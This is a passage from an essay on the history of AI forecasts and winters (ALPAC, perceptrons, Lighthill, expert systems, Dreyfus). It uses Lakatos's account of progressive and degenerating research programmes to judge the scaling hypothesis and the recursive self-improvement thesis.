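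The committee was right about the systems it examined and about the near future. Prószéky recalls in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* that adding more knowledge of word forms, grammar and meaning had not brought the improvements researchers expected. The field changed in the 1990s, when large collections of text became available for programs to learn from. Language models now translate routinely. The 1966 evidence was therefore specific to programs that relied on hand-written rules, but people who gave up on machine translation altogether treated that evidence as if it applied to every approach. Pierce's remark about scale has held up better than anything else in the report, although he was thinking of tools for linguists, not machines that would learn a language from text.

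### Minsky and Papert on neural networks

Neural networks were the main rival to symbolic programs. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a kind he called the perceptron and claimed it was the first machine capable of original ideas. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by changing the weights.

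Minsky and Seymour Papert ran a laboratory at MIT that worked on symbolic programs and competed with perceptron projects for funding. In 1969 they published proofs of what a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights could not do. For example, suppose a perceptron takes two points as input and should switch on when exactly one is lit. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*.

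- With only the first point lit, it must switch on, so *a* > *t*.
- With only the second lit, it must switch on, so *b* > *t*.
- With neither lit, it must stay off, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With both lit, it must stay off, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The first two conditions imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one point is lit, another detects that both are, and a final unit switches on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert proved related results for larger problems, such as telling whether the number of lit points is odd or whether all the lit points connect. A one-layer machine could solve these only with an impractically large number of component detectors.

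The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, reviewed this episode in their 1988 paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They explain that the proofs do not apply to networks with more layers, which Rosenblatt had already studied. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would lead nowhere, and they called testing this judgment an important research problem. Very few people tried, and by 1970 work on neural networks had shrunk to a few underfunded efforts.

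A rough calculation suggests that the proofs justified only a small update. Suppose someone in 1969 gave a 0.30 chance that the first human-level AI would be a neural network, with 0.05 for one-layer networks and 0.25 for all others. Ruling out one-layer networks leaves 0.25 out of 0.95, or about 0.26. Minsky and Papert's intuition about deeper networks was expert opinion and might have lowered the figure somewhat further, though they had an interest in the answer. The field behaved as if it had fallen almost to zero.

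The lack of results from neural networks in the 1970s was weak evidence against the method, because hardly anyone was working on it. In the 1980s researchers trained networks with several layers by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. A book about such networks, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, sold six thousand copies on its first day on sale. Today's language models are also neural networks trained this way. This success was not obvious at the time. Dreyfus and Dreyfus sympathised with the revival but thought that neural networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

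### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. His survey, which criticized symbolic programs, appeared with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

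Lighthill found that most people in the field were disappointed, and he singled out one general cause, the "combinatorial explosion". Many programs solved problems by trying out combinations of facts or moves, and the number of combinations grows explosively as there are more of them to combine. A program with 10 options at each of 10 steps has 10 billion sequences to consider. With 20 options, it has about 10 trillion. Doubling the number of facts or moves to choose from multiplies the work by about a thousand, so faster computers soon stop helping.

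He argued that programs avoided the explosion only when their designers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. Chess programs, for example, relied on formulas people had devised for judging a position, and the best still played only as well as an English county club player. He concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". He also reported that people who had studied the work commonly believed nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system that could learn and organise a large body of knowledge.

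That last expectation proved correct. He was also largely right that AI would split into specialised fields, since during the 1970s researchers turned from general problem solving to programs for particular kinds of expertise. Some of his other judgements were less accurate, such as his view that recognising handwritten characters was completely out of reach. Because of the survey, British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

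John McCarthy, another founder of the field, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had devised many ways of reducing it. He conceded that the inventors of certain general problem-solving schemes had made predictions that failed, but he thought people would keep inventing such schemes and that one would most likely prove adequate eventually. He therefore took the failures as evidence against particular schemes, whereas Lighthill took them as evidence against all general-purpose programs. McCarthy's position looks better today, but it was also much harder to prove wrong, because he gave no date and no number of failed schemes that would have changed his mind.

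Combinatorial explosion is a mathematical fact that affects every method that has to search through combinations, including current ones. How much it matters depends on how well the search is guided. In 1972 the guidance had to come from programmers, because machine learning worked only on tiny problems such as recognising a handful of spoken words. Neural networks later learned such guidance from data. Modern chess programs still search, but many judge positions with a network trained on a vast number of examples. Lighthill's observation that performance depends on detailed knowledge has held up well, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to put that knowledge in by hand, field by field.

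| Finding | What the evidence covered | What many people concluded | What happened after neural networks returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers translate scientific text badly (ALPAC) | Programs with hand-written rules and dictionaries | Machine translation is hopeless | Programs that learn from text translate well |
| Perceptrons cannot solve some simple problems (Minsky and Papert) | Networks with one layer of adjustable weights | Neural networks have no future | Networks with many layers became the leading method |
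| Search grows explosively (Lighthill) | Every method that searches, unless something guides it | General-purpose programs are remote, whatever the method | Learned guidance made many searches manageable |

Nobody could have filled in the last column in 1973, but a careful reader could have filled in the second column for the perceptron, because readers can check the assumptions of a proof. Filling it in for translation and search was harder, because people had to guess which features of the existing programs had caused the failure.

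### What computer scientists expected in 1972

At about this time, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence were asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said later than that (the figures are rounded). The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

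These respondents had neither been swept up in hype nor given up on AI. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that their median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys up to 2015, which tended to give thirty or forty. The respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who chose fifty may have meant thirty-five. About half of those who answered a question on the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Powell (2023) recounts that ten researchers met at Lake Como in the same year to discuss the social implications of their work. They predicted risks from machine intelligence but put off doing anything about them until the technology was more capable.

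By 2022, fifty years after the survey, no computer had reached the level of an adult human across the board, so the 59 percent who chose an earlier period were wrong. But if human-level AI arrives by the mid-2030s, the median answer will have been only a little over a decade too early, which is good for a fifty-year forecast. The respondents could not have known which method would produce human-level AI. Their rough accuracy may be luck, but it would show that a forecast can come close on the date even if the forecaster's favourite method fails.

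We can't tell from the survey how much the disappointments had changed people's minds, because Muehlhauser found no earlier survey of the kind to compare it with, and no later one until 2005. He reads the histories as showing that by the early to mid 1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. If he is right, researchers mostly postponed their predicted dates, as Good had done.

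### Expert systems and the second winter

Interest returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, whose rules came from human specialists. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and was developing 500 more. Over the decade, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars a year to billions.

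In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

Some researchers saw trouble coming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 panel at the field's main American conference. The moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case in which the Japanese project and every start-up failed, a US military programme to build self-driving vehicles and other intelligent machines collapsed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", though he did not think it very likely.

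The panellists disagreed about what would cause an AI winter. Roger Schank of Yale worried about large companies that had staffed AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. When those groups disappointed, he expected executives to complain to senior officials and funding to disappear. John McDermott, who had built R1, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against the whole field, since they would still have useful programs and would learn what to expect from them. When an audience member asked for examples of successful systems other than R1, McDermott named several but could not say how much money they saved.

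Schank was closer to the truth. *This week in The History of AI*, a web column, dates the winter to three years after the meeting, in 1987. The column credits the warning to both Schank and Minsky, but Minsky was not on this panel. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without producing the intelligent computers its planners had described.

Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mostly about narrow products, and though he calls the evidence mixed, the press of the time offers some support. A 1984 article in *Fortune* said that expert systems had no better claim to intelligence than many ordinary programs. It quoted or paraphrased Minsky and Schank as saying that the systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. Someone who thought human-level AI was twenty years away and someone who thought it was a century away could both have expected these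 products to disappoint. In that case, the Bayes factor between their views was close to 1, and neither had much reason to change their mind.

The collapse was stronger evidence against the hope that adding more hand-written rules would be enough, and anyone who held that hope should have lost confidence in it. B. Chandrasekaran, another panellist, complained that people were looking at a few systems and assuming that more of the same would work, for instance by running 30,000 rules instead of a few. But the evidence concerned hand-written rules. It did not show that making a system larger always fails, and larger neural networks trained on more text have since worked very well. Schank was sceptical of easy routes to intelligence, but *Where's the AI* describes a view closer to the one that succeeded, in which a sufficiently efficient machine could connect things without representing anything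 explicitly, so that intelligence would come "for free".

### Forecasts from computing power

Published forecasts are further evidence that the boom was not about human-level AI. In a collection of 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three from 1971 to 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. None had much to do with expert systems. In all three, the forecaster estimated the computing power of the human brain and worked out when computers would match it if current trends continued.

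This was a change from the early years, when some researchers thought existing machines might be nearly powerful enough. In 1961 Minsky said he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but that it was still possible. A smartphone from 2015 calculates about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704 did.

The best-known forecast of this type is Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave these dates because AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for decades. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware and described several routes, including intelligent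 computers, computer networks, closer links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, but 2030 has not yet passed.

The failure of any one AI method does little to weaken a forecast based on computing power. The collapse of expert systems gave Moravec and Vinge little reason to change their dates, because the price of computing kept falling. But such a forecast also assumes that someone will find the right software soon after the hardware is good enough, which no one can test by looking at hardware trends. Forecasters also learn little along the way, because if a method fails while computers are still far weaker than a brain, believers in the forecast can always say that it is too early to tell.

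### The warning from Dreyfus

Hubert Dreyfus is the strongest candidate for someone who knew in advance which failures were coming. He wrote a critique, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence," for the RAND Corporation in 1965. His central objection was that nobody could break down the context in which people act into separate facts and rules for a program to use.

Around 1970 Terry Winograd wrote a program that could follow instructions in English about coloured blocks on a table. Researchers hoped to build many such miniature worlds and gradually combine them until they covered everyday life. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argue that this could not have worked, because the parts of everyday life are not self-contained. Understanding business or the theatre already requires the common sense that the combined program was supposed to acquire at the end. Researchers tried for years to write common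 sense down as facts and rules, with little success, and Winograd lost faith in the approach. By 1992 Hubert Dreyfus considered symbolic AI a degenerating research programme, meaning one that no longer predicts new facts.

Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that the AI community had hardly responded to the argument, and had often misrepresented it when it did. Dreyfus's warning deserves more credit than a later explanation would, because he named the obstacle before researchers ran into it.

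However, Dreyfus's warning was narrower than it sounded. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running symbolic programs. His claims held up for that paradigm, but many are false of digital computers in general, since language models run on them and handle context well. His later doubts about neural networks have held up less well. In 1988 he and his brother suggested that a network might need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, before it could generalise as people do. Language models have no such body and still generalise across a very wide range of tasks.

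Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the distinction more clearly in 1961. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, much like a neural network, in which groups of components would work together and no single component would have an easily described job. He doubted the machines of his day without giving up on the goal. He was also cautious about the alternative, and wrote in 1963 that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two.

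At the same 1961 event, McCarthy told John Pierce that Pierce's picture of computers was almost completely false because it was static. Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. Three years later he became chairman of the committee on machine translation.

Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent less than 15 hours studying the field in those years, mostly talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't know this, because he read the critics already knowing how the next fifty years went. A reader in the 1960s would also have had to separate the good critics from the bad. For example, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic ruled out machine intelligence, but didn't explain why the same theorem didn't rule out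 intelligent brains.

### How much two cases can show

Two AI winters are too few to show that a method's failure is never much evidence about AI in general. Even their boundaries are uncertain. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, for instance, describes the years from about 1975 to 1985 as a boom, though others count much of that period as the first winter. Someone could estimate the next method's chances by pooling all of AI's failed methods, but that would take more than two cases.

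Hindsight also affects which cases people remember. Because neural networks eventually succeeded, they are famous as a method that researchers abandoned too soon. McCarthy listed other approaches that the field had tentatively rejected by 1973, including random search and the extrapolation of sequences. Hardly anyone now complains that critics of those approaches were too harsh. Without knowing how many rejected methods deserved rejection, we can't say how often pessimists generalise too far. The published forecasts have the opposite bias. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, so the record of forecasts may contain too many optimists and make the failures look larger than they were.

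For recursive self-improvement, the most important limit of this evidence is that both winters began before machines had started to do AI research. The programs of 1973 could not design better programs of their own kind, and expert systems could not write the rules for the next expert system without specialists to supply them. The winters therefore gave people good reason to distrust forecasts that machines would reach that point soon, but they did not test the claim that AI systems doing AI research would speed up further progress.

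## Progressive and degenerating research programmes

Neither AI winter tested the feedback claim, so someone who accepted it in 1965 could have kept believing it through both. It is hard to tell from any one failed forecast whether that would have been good judgement or stubbornness. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought it was better to look at how people revise a theory over many years and whether their revisions lead them to predict anything new.

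### Lakatos's test

In his BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argued that scientists do not abandon a theory merely because some facts contradict it. They work on a *research programme*, a series of theories that share a *hard core* of claims. They surround the core with a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, which they are willing to change. The core of Newton's programme is his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out that these laws predict nothing about the night sky without auxiliary hypotheses about the planets.

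When a prediction fails, researchers follow the programme's *negative heuristic*, a rule against blaming the core, and its *positive heuristic*, a set of suggestions for what to change instead. For instance, if a planet strays from its predicted orbit, Newtonians check whether the atmosphere has distorted their observations, and then look for an unknown body pulling on the planet. They found Neptune this way, but also proposed Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

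On its own, a rule that protects the core would permit any excuse. Lakatos therefore set two conditions for calling a programme *progressive*, which Anta (2025), in *Intellectual inflation*, quotes in full:

- **Theoretical progress:** each new theory in the series predicts some new and unexpected fact.
- **Empirical progress:** observation confirms some of these predictions.

A programme that fails either condition is *degenerating*. Its supporters usually fit the theory to facts that others have already discovered. Lakatos's main example was Marxism. When workers' living standards rose instead of falling, Marxists devised a theory of imperialism to explain why.

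Lakatos's favourite example of progress was Halley's comet. In Newton's day many people took comets for warnings from God, and Kepler had thought that they travelled in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets move in ellipses and therefore return. Edmond Halley used the theory to study a comet he had seen in 1682, and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. It reappeared that December, after both men had died. Lakatos claimed that Halley had calculated the return "to the minute", but the real forecast was much rougher. It was still impressive because rival theories gave no reason to expect the comet at all.

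A prediction is new in this sense only if rival programmes do not also make it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos later accepted an amendment by his co-author Elie Zahar, under which an already known fact can also count if nobody designed the core to explain it. Einstein's theory therefore gets credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which had puzzled astronomers for decades.

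A programme can be progressive even if every particular theory in it turns out to be false. Whether it is degenerating therefore depends on how its supporters respond to a failed forecast, not on the failure itself.

### Symbolic AI

The core idea of symbolic AI was that intelligence consists of applying rules to symbols that stand for facts. Its supporters could change their minds about which facts a program needed and how to organise them without giving up this idea. They had some early success in the late 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon showed that computers could do more than calculate, because their symbols could stand for anything.

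Researchers who tried to write programs that understood children's stories found that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Minsky had hoped that a catalogue of about ten million facts would be enough, but by 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called symbolic AI "a paradigm case" of a degenerating research programme. His account of degeneration is looser than Lakatos's and leaves out new predictions. In it, a programme does well in a small area, meets problems that resist its techniques as it expands, and loses its researchers once a better alternative appears. His verdict mostly holds even if we take predictions into account. Symbolic AI's boldest prediction, that researchers could reach general intelligence by extending and combining programs for miniature worlds, failed.

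The programme's last major defence was Cyc, a ten-year project led by Douglas Lenat to write down the common knowledge that people rely on when they read, such as the fact that when the president is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat gave the project a 60 percent chance of success. Because a large collection of facts is slow to search, he planned to study what extra knowledge people use to avoid long searches and add that too. Dreyfus objected that this would only add more facts to search through.

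By Lakatos's standards, Lenat deserves some credit for making the risky prediction that Cyc would start learning from books and articles by itself once it had enough facts. It never did so in the way he had hoped. By then, the programme's positive heuristic had shrunk to adding more knowledge after every failure.

Newell and Simon had also defended the programme by saying that the main evidence for it was the absence of any specific rival explanation of intelligence. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, shows that arguments of this kind can be sound. If scientists try hard to find an alternative and fail, that suggests that few alternatives exist, which makes the theory they already have more likely to be true. But the argument works only if people have looked, and in the 1970s hardly anyone was looking at neural networks. The argument lost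 its force when neural networks returned in the 1980s. The claim that language models must be the way to human-level AI because nothing else works likewise depends on how hard people have tried anything else.

Dreyfus wrote that the failure of symbolic AI "does not mean that this sort of AI is impossible", since nobody had proved that, although he saw no reason to think it could ever succeed. Calling a programme degenerating is a judgement about its record so far. It doesn't prove that the programme can never succeed, and it is even weaker evidence against AI by other methods. In the same book, Dreyfus described several other methods that researchers were already trying.

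### The scaling of neural networks

Today's leading programme rests on the idea that general learning methods improve with more computing power and data. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) calls this "the central organizing principle of modern deep learning". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, trace it partly to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that, across seventy years of AI research, general methods of learning and search had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of a particular task.

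Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is about a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts data it has not seen before. As computing power *C* increases, the loss falls along a curve called a power law:

loss = *a* × *C*<sup>−*k*</sup>

Here *a* and *k* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. In an early study, from 2017, *k* ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across different tasks. Ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by 15 percent when *k* is 0.07 and by 55 percent when *k* is 0.35.

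This led to new predictions that came true. The curve continued as models grew to hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), though sceptics had expected it to flatten. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This is about as close as AI has come to the prediction of Halley's comet's return, because OpenAI calculated in advance a number that people expecting a plateau would not have predicted.

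The strong version is that new abilities appear as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute it, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. This is a little too harsh, because a sceptic could have bet against even the vague claim that "larger models will be able to do many more kinds of task", and would have lost. But they are right that researchers mostly noticed particular abilities after they had appeared, so those abilities do not count as successful predictions.

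Some of the surprise also came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose a model gets credit for a sum only if all ten digits are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it solves about one sum in a thousand. At 80 percent per digit it solves 11 percent of the sums, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent. Steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden leap on whole sums. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a 2023 study in which apparent leaps in arithmetic disappeared once researchers gave credit for partly correct answers.

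Recursive self-improvement depends on a model's ability to do AI research, and the power law does not predict how low the loss must be for a model to have that ability. The best-confirmed part of the programme is therefore only indirect evidence that recursive self-improvement will arrive.

Developers have also changed their recipe several times, and these changes did not all have the same standing.

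**More data.** The OpenAI researchers who published scaling laws for language models in 2020 included data in their formulas but favoured increasing model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their remark that "Big models may be more important than big data." In 2022 DeepMind found that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. This implied that a smaller model trained on more text should beat a larger one that used the same computing power. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size of its predecessor, learned from more than four times as much text and performed better. This revision was progressive because the researchers kept the programme's core, changed an assumption and correctly predicted something new.

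Even so, the formulas are less solid than the word "law" suggests. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says there is no universal scaling law and that researchers fit different functions to different cases. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) states the rule as smooth improvement when size, data and computing power grow "in the correct ratios". This wording is harmless if researchers work out the ratios beforehand, but nothing could count against the rule if they blamed the ratios whenever a model performed worse than expected.

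Reinforcement learning is much older than large language models. In 1992 Dreyfus described it as a way for programs to learn from results, without an expert to choose the examples. One program had reached the level of a good human tournament player at backgammon by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Dreyfus thought that anything like human intelligence would require programs to cope with unfamiliar situations and work out what was relevant in them, and that nobody knew how to achieve either. Training on huge amounts of text has since brought programs much closer to both. Sutton's idea of general learning methods covers reinforcement learning, but the scaling laws of 2020 did not include it.

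Models also do better when they write out many steps before answering. Sutton had broadly anticipated the benefit of using more computation when answering, since he had named search as well as learning, but the 2020 scaling laws dealt only with training. *The Geometry of Thought* notes that writing out steps let large models do arithmetic and multi-step inference that small models could not do however people prompted them. Researchers discovered this without anyone having deduced it from the power law.

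Scaling is clearly progressive if its core is Sutton's claim about general methods and computing power. But many people held the narrower view that larger models trained to predict more text would be enough. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were additions from outside that view, so these people should not count the results as a success for it. The same rule would apply if language models stalled and some further addition restarted progress.

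### The self-improvement thesis

The core of the recursive self-improvement thesis is the feedback claim and Good's reason for it, which is that designing machines is intellectual work. Its supporters have changed most of the assumptions around this core. Good imagined a neural network that learned by reinforcement, Yudkowsky in 2008 imagined a program that rewrites its own algorithm, and most people now imagine language models doing the work of a research company. Good changed his predicted dates several times. Vinge expected the timing to depend on hardware, while recent writers worry more about whether good ideas will become too hard to find.

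For decades the thesis produced few predictions apart from dates, and the dates that have passed were wrong. Good's guess about neural networks was excellent, but it did not follow from the core of the thesis. Someone with the same belief in feedback could just as well have favoured symbolic programs, so his success adds little support for the thesis.

A better candidate is the growing share of AI research that AI does. In 1965, when no program could do such work, Good's argument implied that machines would one day take it over. According to company records, this is now happening. However, some rivals of the thesis also predict this automation. Lambert expects much of it without the acceleration. The automation therefore supports the arrival claim much more than the feedback claim.

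Only believers in feedback predict that it will accelerate progress without extra people or chips. Recent work has made that prediction much more precise. For example, Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition for sustained acceleration. In Lakatos's terms, the feedback thesis has begun to make theoretical progress but not yet clearly empirical progress.

A sceptic could say of the same history that believers attach the thesis to whichever method is in fashion. When that method disappoints, they move to the next one and never admit that the thesis itself has failed. Marxists did much the same when they explained each revolution that happened in a country where their theory had not predicted one.

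Defenders can reply that neither Good's version of the thesis nor Chalmers's ever depended on a particular method. If so, applying the thesis to a new method is no more a rescue than applying Newton's laws to a newly discovered planet.

This reply is right about the feedback claim, but it also implies that a method's success can't count in favour of the thesis. The reply doesn't defend forecasts with dates. Most of these depend on a particular method, so anyone who transfers such a forecast to a new method has revised it and should be somewhat less confident in it.

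Lakatos offers a way to judge each move. In a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he allows scientists to replace any part of a theory if the replacement correctly predicts new facts. The change from self-rewriting programs to automated research does fairly well by this standard so far, because it gives people things to measure, such as how much research AI completes without help and how fast algorithms improve.

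Loosening the term "recursive self-improvement" does worse. Using it as broadly as Ord does is harmless if people say so. But anyone who cited a loop that soon fizzled out as confirmation of an intelligence explosion would be saving the thesis by making it claim less. Anta quotes a passage in which Lakatos calls this kind of reinterpretation "content-decreasing" and dismisses it as merely verbal.

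People can also drift from the original question without noticing. Hartmann quotes Lakatos's complaint that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to explain how strongly evidence supports scientific theories and ended up studying whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Believers in an intelligence explosion would drift in the same way if they ended up discussing only how much code AI writes.

### How long to wait

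Lakatos never specified how long a programme could go without a successful prediction. Paul Feyerabend saw that supporters could therefore ask, "why not wait a bit longer?" (quoted in Branahl 2024, *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*). He argued that requiring scientists and funders to abandon degenerating programmes would end some that would have recovered, but that without this requirement, calling a programme degenerating has no consequences.

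Research programmes do recover. Copernicus's theory implied that nearer stars should appear to shift slightly as the Earth orbits the Sun, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published the theory. Neural networks also recovered, after a much shorter wait.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more embarrassing case. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating, and that the rival programme based on heredity was doing better. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents. Heredity could not explain such a large change between generations, and the environmental programme then did better than its rival.

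Lakatos answered that his job was to appraise programmes, not to tell scientists what to do. He asked only that supporters of a degenerating programme keep an honest public record of its failures. According to the encyclopedia, his surviving letters contain no fuller answer to Feyerabend.

Branahl thinks part of the trouble comes from having only two categories, and proposes a third for *stagnant* programmes. A programme is stagnant if it meets four conditions:

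1. It has gone so long without a confirmed prediction that its own researchers see a problem.
2. No rival programme is doing better.
3. An outside limit is holding it back, such as an experiment that nobody can yet build or afford. The cause is not a false core or a badly posed question.
4. It matters too much to give up.

This describes the self-improvement thesis fairly well for most of its history. Nobody could test the feedback claim before machines could do AI research. People who expected human researchers to keep improving AI at their usual pace were right about those decades, but believers in the thesis also expected that pace until machines took over the research, so the evidence favoured neither side. Branahl sets no universal time limit but suggests, as a cautious estimate, the remaining lifetime of whoever proposed the theory. Good, who proposed this one, died in 2009 without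 seeing it tested.

The excuse is getting weaker because people can begin to check whether progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. If supporters still have no confirmed prediction once AI has clearly passed the automation threshold, the programme will be degenerating rather than stagnant.

Branahl's third condition is the hardest to apply, because a flaw in the core can look like an outside limit to the people working on the programme. Lenat could have said that symbolic AI was held back only because the facts had not all been entered yet. The second condition helps in that case, since neural networks were already doing better. The scaling programme would be stagnant if language models stalled because investors stopped paying for chips, but degenerating if they stalled despite plenty of chips, data and effort, and more clearly so if another method were advancing.

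### What to work on and what to believe

Much of the argument about degenerating programmes is about where people should work, and that depends on more than which programme is most likely to succeed. In the rough example from 1969, someone had reason to give neural networks about a 0.26 chance of producing the first human-level AI, so they should have expected some other method to succeed first. But so few people were studying neural networks that a new researcher might still have done the most good by joining them.

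An engineer can sensibly work on language models because they are useful and well funded, while doubting that they will ever automate AI research. When researchers leave a field because funding has ended, their departure is weak evidence about whether its core claims were false.

Progressive programmes can also be wrong. Newton's was progressive for a very long time, but its core turned out to be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's test could guide belief only if he added the principle that progressive programmes are more likely to be true or close to the truth. He urged Karl Popper, his former mentor, to accept such a principle, but his own account had the same gap.

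Bayes's theorem helps to fill this gap. As in Dorling's calculation, a result raises the odds of a theory only if the theory made that result more probable than its rivals did. This is why new predictions matter, and why the automation of research does little to settle the dispute about feedback.

Hartmann quotes Lakatos's view that the probability approach to knowledge "has been degenerating for a long time", and replies that it has since become progressive. One advantage of the probability approach for setting beliefs is that it specifies how much they should change. Someone who learns only that a programme is degenerating knows that they should be less confident, but not whether to lower their probability from 0.5 to 0.45 or to 0.05.

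### Signs that the thesis is degenerating

Supporters of the recursive self-improvement thesis will probably have to explain some disappointments whether or not it is true. The table gives examples of explanations that would make the thesis more informative and others that would only protect it from refutation.

| What happens | Progressive response | Degenerating response |
|---|---|---|
| Language models stall before they can automate AI research | Name the missing ability, and predict how research will change once a method provides it | Move the old forecast to the next popular method and give it a later date |
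| AI does nearly all AI research, but progress does not speed up | Blame a particular shortage, such as chips, and correctly predict how much relieving it will help | Decide that AI has not really passed the threshold |
| AI produces far more papers and code | Show that new models need less computing power for the same results, at an increasing rate | Treat the amount of output as proof of acceleration |
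| Progress speeds up briefly and then levels off | Predict the next slowdown from how fast research is getting harder | Call any speed-up an intelligence explosion |

The row about papers and code resembles what Anta calls "intellectual inflation", in which a field produces much more work but no better predictions or explanations. AI makes such inflation easier because it can write papers and code very cheaply.

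The thesis would become degenerating after a series of bad excuses, not just one, especially if people who expect no acceleration kept predicting the pace of progress correctly in the meantime.

The feedback claim also allows a more definite answer to Feyerabend than most theories do, because it describes a loop and people can estimate how long each cycle takes. If a cycle took three months, AI would complete twenty in five years. If each cycle made progress 10 percent faster, progress at the end would be almost seven times as fast as at the start, which would be hard to miss. Believers who saw no acceleration five years after AI passed the threshold could still ask for more time, but they would need measurements showing that cycles take much longer than three months or speed up progress by much less than 10 percent.

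## What repeated failures say about the next method

When a method disappoints, believers in recursive self-improvement can predict that the next one will achieve it instead. Doing this once is reasonable, but by the fifth time they should suspect that the methods share some problem and that the next one will have it too. The more alike the methods are, the more the earlier failures should count against the next one.

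### Learning about the stack from the bags

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains the reasoning with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally reveal little about a whole bag, but here they can be fairly sure that the rest are black, because they have learned that each bag in the stack holds only one colour.

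A *hierarchical Bayesian model* turns this into a calculation. Its lower level describes the mix of colours in each bag, and its upper level describes the stack's average colour and how uniform each bag tends to be. Every marble can change beliefs at both levels, and beliefs about the stack then affect predictions about the next bag. When Kemp and colleagues fixed the upper level in advance, 20 earlier bags made no difference to the predictions about a new one.

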